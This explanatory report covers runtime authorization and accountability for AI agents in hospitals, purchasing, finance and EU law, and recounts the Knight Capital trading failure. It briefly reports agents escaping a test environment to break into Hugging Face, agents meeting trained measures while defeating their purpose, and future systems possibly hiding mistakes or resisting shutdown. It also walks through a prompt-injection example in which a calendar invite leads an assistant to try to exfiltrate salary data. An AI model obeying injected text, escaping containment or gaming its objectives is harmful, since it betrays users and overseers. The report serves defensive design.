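# Runtime authorization for AI agents in finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and defence

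## What runtime authorization is, and what legitimacy and accountability demand of it

Runtime authorization is a check, at the moment an AI agent tries to act, on whether it may take that action. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and takes them through tools, such as sending a payment, changing a setting or writing to a medical record. It acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called the principal, and the principal's grant of part of that authority to the agent is called a delegation. Banks, hospitals, control rooms and armed forces had rules about who may permit an action long before AI agents existed, and those rules are the obvious place to look for what the check should contain.

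Take an agent on a hospital ward. A patient's kidneys are clearing a blood thinner more slowly than they did last week. The agent has read the blood results and is about to halve the dose in the hospital's prescribing system. Four questions arise before the new dose takes effect:

1. Who is acting? Establishing this is **authentication**. The prescribing system needs proof that the request comes from this agent and no other software, and needs to know for whom the agent is working.
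2. May it do this? Deciding so is **authorization**, and the decision concerns this drug, this patient, this size of change and this moment.
3. Did the permission come from someone entitled to give it? A permission has **legitimacy** when the person who gave it had the right to do so, under rules that bind that person.
4. Who answers for the result? **Accountability** is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an act to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

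Software can handle authentication and authorization by itself. Legitimacy depends on the law and the hospital's own rules, and accountability depends partly on bodies outside the hospital, so a technical check can at most provide evidence of them. Much of the difficulty is in recording that evidence so that a machine can test it in time and a tribunal can read it later.

The word "runtime" marks a contrast with most computer systems, which grant permission well in advance. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* calls this standing authority. A nurse's login, for example, carries the same permissions every day until an administrator changes them, which works because the hospital trusts the nurse's judgment. An agent receives a goal, works out its own steps, retries when something blocks it and changes its plan as it goes, so whoever sets its permissions cannot foresee every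 step it will attempt. The essay proposes tying authority to a purpose and a period, and checking at each action whether the delegation still holds. Facts also change after permission is granted. If the consultant took the patient off the dosing protocol an hour ago, a permission that was valid this morning no longer is.

### Where a permission gets its legitimacy

Political theorists mostly discuss the legitimacy of governments and laws, but a single permission raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The closest treatment of it for software is *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. The report separates what a system is able to do from what it has a right to do. People keep the two apart through rules, professional norms and the knowledge that they may have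 to answer for their actions. In software, the distinction exists only where someone has built in controls to enforce it, and without them a system acts up to the limit of its abilities.

Bucci and Lu trace a person's right to act to a role, a contract, a legal instrument or a recognised relationship, such as a parent's to a child. They trace an organisation's to statute, agreement or the terms on which it operates in a regulated field. No automated system generates its own authority, so every legitimate action by an agent depends on a chain of delegations that starts with a principal who already had the right to act. If nobody can reconstruct that chain, the basis of the action is unclear.

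An act can pass every technical test and still be illegitimate. Suppose that the hospital's IT administrator, faced with a backlog of dose reviews, gives the agent a role that includes editing medication orders. When the agent changes a dose, the system verifies its identity, finds a matching permission and authorizes the change. But the administrator is not allowed to prescribe and so could not delegate that power, and no prescriber had delegated it. The permission is therefore illegitimate, but nothing in the computer system shows this.

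An agent's action can also be illegitimate without anyone overstepping. The tokens and access settings that represent a permission inside a computer record less than the legal and organisational arrangements behind it. A consultant may let the agent adjust doses for stable patients, after the morning round, by no more than a quarter. If the system stores only that the agent "may adjust doses", it will let the agent halve a dose, against the consultant's intention. For runtime authorization to be legitimate, the permission therefore has to identify the principal and the source of the principal's right, and state its scope, meaning the limits on which acts, on what, up to what amount and until when. The enforcement point, a component outside the agent that can refuse its actions, has to be able to verify all of this.

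### What accountability adds

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People often use the word in the first sense, as praise meaning roughly openness or good conduct. In the second sense, accountability is an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account. The second sense matters for authorization because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

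Bovens sets out the parts of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European government. An actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct to a forum, which can be any person or body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not be the one who delegated the power. For example, a court is not the principal of the official it tries, nor is a professional association the principal of its members. The forum does not have to punish anyone either. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, and those consequences can be as informal as damaging publicity.

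Two common safety features fall short of this standard. A hospital that publishes all its agent's actions has achieved transparency, but if no particular body has the task of examining them and no one is obliged to explain, there is no accountability. A button that halts the agent gives the ward control, which can operate entirely through orders given beforehand; accountability looks back at what somebody did. (It also works forwards to some extent, since people who expect questions adjust their conduct.)

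An act can be legitimate without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose a hospital consultant with full power to prescribe authorizes an agent to change doses by up to half, within limits approved by the hospital's medicines committee. The delegation is legitimate, but the agent works through a login shared by the whole ward, and the prescribing system overwrites the old dose without recording which delegation authorized the change. The patient then has a stroke. The consultant blames the committee's limits, the committee blames the software supplier, and the supplier blames the hospital's settings. An inquiry cannot determine which of them is right.

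This is an instance of the problem of many hands. Bovens writes that conduct in large organisations often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, blame its head, blame any member, or judge each person on their own contribution. The last approach is the fairest but requires the most evidence. Bovens gives the example of medicine, where a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far the individual physician's performance met professional standards. An authorization record is tamper-evident evidence of who permitted which act, under which rule, and what then happened. Without one, an inquiry into the stroke can do little except hold the hospital liable as a body.

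DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an agent cannot, at least for now, be the one who answers for its decisions. A human operator knows that a bad decision may mean losing a job or a licence, and this influences what they decide. An agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but these are repairs, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Better foresight does not solve this problem, because a system may predict that a shortcut will hide a problem and still take it if its task rewards completion.

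We hold the makers and users of autopilots and medical devices liable, not the devices themselves. DeBardeleben agrees that liability gives organisations a reason to take care, but argues that it affects an individual act only if the organisation has already turned it into preventive controls and usable evidence. Otherwise, it applies only after something has gone wrong. Future systems might come to care about their own continuation and so respond to penalties as people do, but they would then also have a reason to conceal their mistakes or resist shutdown. The argument is conceptual and has no experimental support, but whether or not liability is enough, it implies that some person or organisation has to be answerable before the agent acts. DeBardeleben adds that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

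### When an act needs a verifiable permission

To demand proof of authority for every file an agent opens would make agents useless. DeBardeleben would set the limits by the possible harm, the uncertainty around the action, how easily someone can undo it and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. These considerations, with one added from the law, yield a test with four parts:

1. *Reversibility.* Can someone undo the act before it does damage? A doctor can delete a draft letter but cannot recall a dose the patient has swallowed.
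2. *Speed.* Will the act be complete before a person could notice and step in?
3. *Harm to others.* Will the loss fall on people other than the principal who chose to use the agent?
4. *Legal reservation.* Does the law let only certain people, such as licensed prescribers or commissioned officers, perform or permit the act?

Legal reservation is enough by itself to require permission. If only a prescriber may change a dose, the agent needs a prescriber's permission even for a trivial and easily corrected change. The other three are matters of degree and aggravate one another. An irreversible act may be the principal's own business if it harms only the principal, but not if it harms strangers. Speed makes the other factors worse because it removes the chance to intervene late. In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face,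 a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 actions over several days, according to DeBardeleben, and no human had directed each step.

An agent that summarises blood results for a doctor meets none of the four conditions, so ordinary access to the record is enough. The agent that halves a dose needs a permission that the system can verify, because the harm would fall on the patient and the law reserves the decision. If the next tablet is due in six hours, speed and irreversibility matter little at first, since a doctor has time to restore the old dose. An agent buying shares with its principal's own money is harder to classify. The purchase is fast and hard to undo, but only the principal bears the loss unless the order is large enough to move the price for everyone else.

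The test is applied to one act at a time, which is a weakness. Ten successive cuts of five per cent may each seem harmless, but together they reduce the dose by about two fifths. A delegation therefore needs a limit on the total change as well as on each step.

Finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and defence stand out because their routine acts meet several of the conditions together. A faulty order can hurt other traders within seconds, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. A wrong switching command in a control room cuts off households that had no part in the decision. A weapon strike cannot be undone. In each sector the law also reserves certain acts for licensed, appointed or commissioned people, and states add a two-person rule for releasing nuclear weapons so that no one can act alone. These people also answer to established forums, including regulators, disciplinary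 tribunals, accident investigators and military courts. DeBardeleben observes that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital, with the law behind both. An agent that takes over the physician's act does not inherit this institutional and legal backing.

### The general rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a general rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it identifies partly through a list of uses in Annex III and partly through the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret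 its output and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These are powers to intervene, and they do not in themselves require a system to wait for permission. An agent that changed doses overnight might well comply if a supervisor could have stopped it. Arguably, only prior approval would be proportionate to the risk of a fast and irreversible act, but the article leaves that inference to the provider.

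The one exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. (The list of high-risk uses, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.) The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, may not act or make a decision on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so their independence may be modest. They confirm only that the match is correct, not that anyone has the right to act on it. The requirement also does not apply in law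 enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

A rule on police searches comes closer to a test of legitimacy. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. It requires police to request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person by running biometric identification on material already collected. The authority's decision is binding and subject to judicial review. If it refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt. The same article requires deployers of any high-risk system to assign oversight to people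 with the competence, training and authority for it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs are useful material for a forum, but they need not show who permitted the system's actions.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers further units of the same type and model. Regardless of this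 exemption, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The effect differs across the four sectors. Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, and fall under the 2027 date. If the dose-changing agent is a medical device that needs outside assessment, its date is in 2028, and the Commission may by then have limited Article 14 for products whose own safety law protects people equally well. Having a doctor approve each change would not take the agent out of the high-risk class, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox reads them, treat human involvement as a condition of compliance that has no bearing on classification. Banks and other financial institutions that follow the governance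 rules of financial services law are treated as fulfilling the Act's duty to monitor a system in use. The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.

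## How an authorization check on an AI agent's action works

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies for its laboratory. The purchasing manager, whose authority comes from the finance director, has delegated to the agent the power to order from approved suppliers until the end of the quarter, up to £500 per order and £2,000 per week. On Monday the stockroom is short of pipette tips, and the agent decides to buy £450 worth.

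At this point nothing has happened outside the agent. The model has produced a structured request that names a tool (the ordering system), an operation (place an order) and its arguments (supplier, goods, quantity, price and delivery address). In their September 2026 review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues treat such a request as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

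The request goes to the enforcement point, which first establishes whose authority the agent is acting on. It verifies the agent's credential, then traces the chain of delegation from the agent to the manager, to the finance director, and finally to the company rules that give the director power to spend. If the agent has passed the job to a sub-agent, the chain has one more link. The enforcement point should fail closed, meaning that it refuses the action if it cannot complete the check.

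Next it compares the exact order with the delegated scope, current policy and current circumstances. The supplier is on the approved list and £450 is under the limit, so the order is within scope. But the company may have frozen laboratory spending on Friday, or a technician may have ordered the same tips an hour ago.

The enforcement point can then permit the order, refuse it or ask a person. Surapani and colleagues point out that a bare "Allow this action?" does not show people what authority they are delegating. They propose that the prompt show the operation, its arguments, the delegated scope, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. It would also offer a few specific choices, such as approving once, narrowing the scope, editing the arguments or refusing. They would reserve these prompts for actions that matter, because people who see too many approve them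 mechanically.

If the answer is yes, the enforcement point issues a permit for this order only. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes how to tie a permit to exact arguments. The authorization service puts the important details of the request into a standard form and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details change. Just before the order leaves for the supplier, the enforcement point computes the digest again from what it is about to send, and refuses if the two differ. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) adds a nonce, a number valid for one use, to stop anyone using the permit twice. The gateway keeps a list of used nonces and rejects any request that repeats one or falls outside a set time window. The agent therefore cannot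 use Monday's permit to buy a laptop, or to buy the tips again on Tuesday. Payment mandates, which record what a customer has agreed an agent may buy, apply the same idea to shopping.

The manager can revoke the permission until the order goes out. After it goes out, the enforcement point signs a record of the request, the chain of principals, the rule that matched, the decision and the outcome. It records refusals too. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later alterations can be detected.

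### Scope, time and running totals

We can state the comparison more exactly. Let S₀ be the set of acts that the first principal may perform, and let S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ be the scopes of the successive delegates, with the agent last. The enforcement point should permit an act *a* at time *t* only if three conditions hold:

1. *Nesting.* Each scope lies within its parent's, so that Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀, and *a* belongs to Sₙ.
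2. *Validity.* At time *t* every delegation in the chain has begun, none has expired and nobody has revoked one.
3. *Cumulative cap.* *E* + *e*(*a*) ≤ *C*, where *e*(*a*) is the effect of the proposed act, *E* is the sum of the effects already counted in the period, and *C* is the cap.

Nesting prevents the manager from giving the agent a power the manager lacks. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state the same condition for chains of agents but leave its full formal treatment to later work.

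The third condition matters because the first two apply to each action separately. Suppose the agent tries to place five orders of £450 during the week. Each is below £500, within scope and within the quarter. The first four total £1,800. The fifth would bring the total to £2,250, so the enforcement point refuses it or refers it to the manager, although it would still allow an order for £200.

Sub-agents can together exceed their parent's spending cap even when each one's scope lies within the parent's. If an agent with a weekly cap of £2,000 gives two sub-agents the same limit, they could spend £4,000 between them. The enforcement point therefore has to keep one running total for everything done under the parent's cap. Even then, if the fourth and fifth orders arrive together, two checks can each read a total of £1,350 and each permit another £450. To prevent this, the system must reserve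 the money in the same indivisible step as it issues the permit, and release it if the order fails. Shajari cites a draft standard, the Agent Action Decision Protocol, that provides for such budgets and reservations. The choice of period also matters, because a calendar week allows £1,800 on Sunday and another £1,800 on Monday, which a rolling seven-day total would prevent.

### What existing systems provide

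Surapani and colleagues organise the subject around a five-layer principal hierarchy. They use "principal" more broadly than usual, for anything whose authority or accountability bears on the act. The human user is at the top, as the source of legitimate authority, followed by the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tools and services that carry out the acts. Authority should narrow as it passes down and remain traceable to the user. They derive seven requirements from the failures they found in 89 sources, chosen from about 180 candidates.

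| Requirement | What it means for the purchasing agent | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The order leads back to the manager as well as to the agent's login | Good within one organisation, weak between organisations |
| Explicit delegation | A machine can test the limits as written | Components exist, but no shared vocabulary for describing a task |
| Narrowing at each step | A sub-agent never receives more power than the agent has | Some tokens guarantee it, but a receiver using another system cannot verify it |
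| Aggregation bounds | The combined use of information stays within the task | Partial at best |
| Temporal validity | The permission ends when the job ends | Tokens expire by the clock, whatever the state of the job |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent control can stop the order | Several working research systems, but no standard for deployment |
| Tamper-resistant audit | The manager can reconstruct what happened | Good within one organisation, weak between organisations |

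Two of the reviewers independently rated ten families of mechanisms against the seven requirements, and at first disagreed on nine of the seventy ratings. Aggregation bounds was the only requirement that no family met more than partially. It concerns information rather than spending. For example, an assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history, an inbox and a list of contacts may infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Ordinary software can enforce the weekly limit in the example because pounds can be added up, but there is no agreed way to add up disclosures or decide when the total exceeds what the task requires.

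The reviewers then checked three designs against the requirements using published specifications, without auditing a live deployment. One used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, with the authorization standard OAuth 2.1. Another was Amazon's managed platform, Bedrock Agents. Both did well on runtime enforcement and on limiting how long permissions last, but neither had a way to narrow authority as it passed from one agent to another. The third, an illustrative design in which an agent delegates to another company's agent, met none of the seven requirements. The reviewers attribute all these failures to components passing along a credential without stating the task it is for. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

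### Why the check sits outside the agent

Instructions and training alone can't reliably keep an agent within its limits, because the agent reads text from many sources and can mistake any of it for an instruction. In **prompt injection**, an attacker plants such text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Surapani and colleagues argue for treating this as a failure of authorization. The agent has permission to read the document, but the document's author has no right to direct the agent. If the agent obeys anyway, it becomes a "confused deputy", security researchers' term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

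In one constructed example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, which is within its scope, and the enforcement point labels the calendar's contents as untrusted. The assistant then follows the instruction in the invitation and tries to fetch the salary record and send an email. The enforcement point refuses both requests because the user gave the assistant permission only to read the calendar and the requests derive from untrusted text, so it does not need to recognise the sentence as malicious.

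Models trained to rank their operator's instructions above third-party text propose fewer unauthorized acts, but an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works two per cent of the time has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Surapani and colleagues add that a trained disposition gives auditors no evidence of a policy decision to examine. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes satisfy the measure they were trained on while defeating its purpose, which is a reason to enforce limits on an agent's actions outside the trained model.

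An outside check limits the damage a misled agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to mislead. If a supplier's page contains an instruction to send the goods to a new address and the purchasing agent follows it, the enforcement point can refuse the order because the address is not in the delegation. If the page falsely states that only the most expensive brand of tips will fit, the agent may order £450 worth from an approved supplier. That order meets all three conditions, so the company then relies on the weekly cap to limit its losses. A stricter rule could forbid any order whose details come from untrusted text, but a purchasing agent gets nearly all its prices and descriptions from suppliers, so it couldn't work under this rule unless the company kept its own trusted catalogue.

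Designers must also choose where outside the agent to put the check. A guard next to the model has access to the task and the text that influenced the request, but it can't stop an agent that reaches the tool by another route. A check at the tool is harder to avoid, but it may receive only a valid login and a plausible order. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. Their example needs more than one because only a guard with access to the whole workflow can trace the email back to the invitation, and only the email service can stop a message that bypassed the guard.

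### Identity, request and execution

Even when a check is well placed, the system can do something other than what the check approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish three links that a system has to secure. *Identity binding* ties a request to a particular agent. *Request binding* ties the permission to a particular request, such as £450 of pipette tips from a named supplier. *Execution binding* ties the permitted request to the action the system takes. Without execution binding, a system that has the other two can still send a different order from the one approved.

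Their own proposal covers the permission with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it meets a company's purchasing policy while keeping the attributes that qualify it private. In the full model, the public part of the proof contains the agent's identifier, fingerprints of the request and its context, the policy version, a nonce and a time. If someone changes any of these, the proof should no longer verify. They offer informal arguments for these security properties and leave complete proofs for later.

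They built a prototype of part of the model and timed one configuration over 20 runs on a desktop computer. Generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309, including program startup time, and the proof was 805 bytes. This delay would not matter for a purchasing agent, but it could for an agent that had to prove every step of a long job. The prototype ties each proof to an agent and a whole plan, but it does not yet cover the context and does nothing to secure execution.

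Better cryptography of the same kind would not fill that last gap, because the agent makes the proof before the act and the proof cannot constrain what the software does later. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest adding evidence from the moment of execution, such as a receipt from trusted hardware. A company can also take the supplier's password away from the agent, so that the enforcement point recomputes the digest and then sends the order itself. Shajari notes that this narrows the gap but does not close it, because the permission may change between the last check and the supplier's acceptance. To close it, the receiving system would have to compare the permission with the current version as part of accepting the order.

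### When a permission ends or shrinks

Revoking the authority of an agent that works for days is harder than switching off a login. Suppose the purchasing agent schedules an order on Tuesday for Thursday morning, and the manager withdraws the agent's authority on Wednesday. The agent stops and the ordering system acknowledges the revocation, but the order still goes out on Thursday because it is already in a queue that no longer needs the agent.

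Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose revoking a permission in two stages. The first is a cut, a permanent ledger entry that retires the permission and prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. The second is a fence at every system that could still carry out an act, which refuses anything that relies on the retired permission. Revocation is complete only when all the fences are in place and the system has accounted for every outstanding item. If a supplier's system provides no evidence either way, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. If a second manager has independently authorized the same work, the work may continue only after an explicit switch to that manager's authority.

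The researchers tested the scheme in 17 cases, using a worker program that scheduled an act before anyone tried to stop it. In the two cases with only a cancellation, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but the act still went through. It also went through in the one case with a cut and no fence. In the two cases with both a cut and a fence, the fence rejected the act. It also did so after a restart and when another program was working from an out-of-date copy of the ledger. All 17 results matched the design's predictions. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to test it. The experiment shows that the fence is what blocks the act, but it ran locally with harmless dummy acts, so it gives little evidence of how many real suppliers could provide a fence. Revocation also does not undo an order that the supplier has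 already accepted.

A permission may also need to be narrowed without being revoked. Shajari cites an example from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchasing agent is authorized for a workflow, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the workflow continues under the old authorization. The proposed remedy is to number each version of the agent's authority and write that number on every permit. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the enforcement point rejects permits with the old number.

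Shajari goes further and proposes that an agent's authority depend on evidence that it can be trusted in present conditions. A test result can be genuine and up to date yet no longer apply. For example, evaluating a trading agent in calm markets provides little evidence of how it will behave in a crash, even if the agent has not changed. The system would then automatically reduce the agent's authority and could restore it later, but never beyond the limit set by the principal.

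The prototype applied this to a simulated broker. The agent's ceiling was $30,000 an order, and company policy let it place orders of up to $10,000 without human approval in normal conditions. When the researcher switched the market to conditions that the evaluation had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000, live trading stopped and orders needed human approval. The agent regained its earlier authority when conditions returned to normal. Under a policy that tolerated more risk, the same evidence and change produced a limit of $5,000 with live trading still allowed, so the amount of authority depends on policy as well as evidence. An order approved before a change but presented after it did not reach the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which was included as a control, had no effect.

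These tests show that the rules worked as written in one simulated setting, but not that anyone could list in advance all the conditions on which a real agent's reliability depends. The system also cannot react to a change that it does not observe. For example, if a supplier lowered the quality of its goods without saying so, the purchasing agent would keep the same authority until somebody reported the change.

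### The search for a standard

In a February 2026 concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project would cover how to identify agents, grant and enforce their permissions, link them to the users they act for, log what they do, and track the prompts and data that influence them. Its main product would be a practice guide, with example systems that NIST would build in its laboratories from commercially available technology.

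The paper is mostly a list of questions for industry, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular act, and whether a user who may see several pieces of data may also see what an agent produces by combining them. It lists OAuth, MCP and four other standards as possible starting points. The first phase would cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources. This narrower scope makes the project manageable, but the failures in the September review were worst where work crosses from one organisation to another.

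NIST accepted comments until 2 April, but the document was still a concept paper when Surapani and colleagues recorded the state of the relevant standards on 16 August. MCP's revision of 28 July requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, and lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when an operation needs them. MCP governs only the link between the agent's software and a tool's server, and does not carry the chain of principals beyond that link. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP builds, was still a draft on 16 August. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft that covered the largest part of the problem, was an individual submission that no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had adopted.

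### What a signature leaves open

The main objection to the whole approach is that a valid signature proves who permitted an act, but not that this person had the right to permit it or that the act was wise. This applies even when the permit is genuine, the digest matches, the total is under the cap and the record is intact.

The hospital's IT administrator could have used a valid key to sign the grant that gave an agent prescribing rights, even though no administrator holds those rights. Surapani and colleagues concede that a signature can show that the holder of a key authorized something, but not that a person understood and intended the particular act that followed, and they do not think more cryptography will help. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández similarly concede that if a programmer encodes the company's policy wrongly, a correct proof will show that an act satisfies the wrong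 policy. A properly signed action can also be unwise, as when the purchasing agent buys tips that fit none of the laboratory's pipettes.

One approach ties an agent's technical permission to the law that is supposed to support it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. It proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry lists each agent as a legal object attached to one or more identified legal persons, such as a company. Machine-readable legal instruments, cryptographically linked to the agent, set out what it may do, and software evaluates them each time the agent acts. An instrument can include a clause incorporating the legislation and court decisions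 in force at that moment. The scheme is intended for governments as well as companies, and one chapter covers defence.

For the purchasing agent, the registry entry would name the company, and an instrument could state that only the finance director may delegate spending and that a manager may pass on authority to spend no more than £500 an order. The enforcement point could then reject a grant from the IT department even if the signature was valid. This answers the first half of the objection to the extent that the register is accurate. Somebody still has to verify that whoever signs for the company has the power to bind it, and correct the entry when the finance director leaves. Courts also apply legal standards such as "reasonable" to the facts afterwards, so an automated check at the time of the act cannot settle what a court will decide.

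Registration helps less with the second half, since a company can validly authorize a foolish purchase. But it does identify a legal person who can be made to answer for the purchase, which accountability in Bovens's sense requires. The open questions Blycha and colleagues list include the governance of the registry, a formal specification and threat model, a legislative basis, and empirical validation.

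## Stock trading: pre-trade limits, Knight Capital and Citigroup

Since 2011, US brokers have had to run an automated check on every order before it reaches a stock exchange. The check is separate from the person or program that produced the order, and it rejects any order over a preset limit. The law holds the broker responsible for the check, so stock trading shows how runtime authorization works, and how it fails, when someone is clearly responsible.

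### The market access rule

A US exchange takes orders only from its member brokers, and each order carries the broker's identifying code. By 2010 many brokers were lending this code to hedge funds and other customers who traded by computer. Some of these arrangements, which traders called "naked" access, let orders reach the exchange without any check by the broker, although the broker was legally responsible for them.

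The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, calculated what a fault could cost. An algorithm that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in the two minutes it might take somebody to notice. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended naked access by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order enters the market:

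- *Credit and capital.* Reject an order that would take a customer over its credit limit or the broker over its own capital limit, counting all their orders together.
- *Errors.* Reject orders with an implausible price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- *Legal restrictions.* Reject orders that do not meet the legal conditions for entry, including orders for securities that the customer may not trade.
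- *Access.* Admit only people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot run the checks on its own orders. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust a customer's limit during the day. The broker may use another company's software, but that company must be independent of the customer in substance as well as on paper. In one exception, the broker may hand specific legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. It may not hand over the credit and error checks, and it remains responsible for every check, including those it hands over. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with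 the rule.

The rule therefore makes clear who may permit an order. The customer decides what to trade, but only the broker can let the order into the market, a right it holds as a member of the exchange. If something goes wrong, the code identifies the broker, the certificate identifies its chief executive, and the SEC can question and penalise the firm.

The rule leaves the size of the limits to the broker. SEC staff expect brokers to base them on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, to record their reasons and to keep the limits up to date.

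### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The following account is from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS to let its customers take part.

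The new code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight's programmers reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

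From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Then 212 parent orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

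Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

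Knight had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 parent orders were genuine. But nothing between SMARS and the exchanges compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no limit on the firm's total exposure could automatically stop orders from going out.

Knight's unmatched trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight relied instead on a screen that showed positions only after trades had happened. The screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

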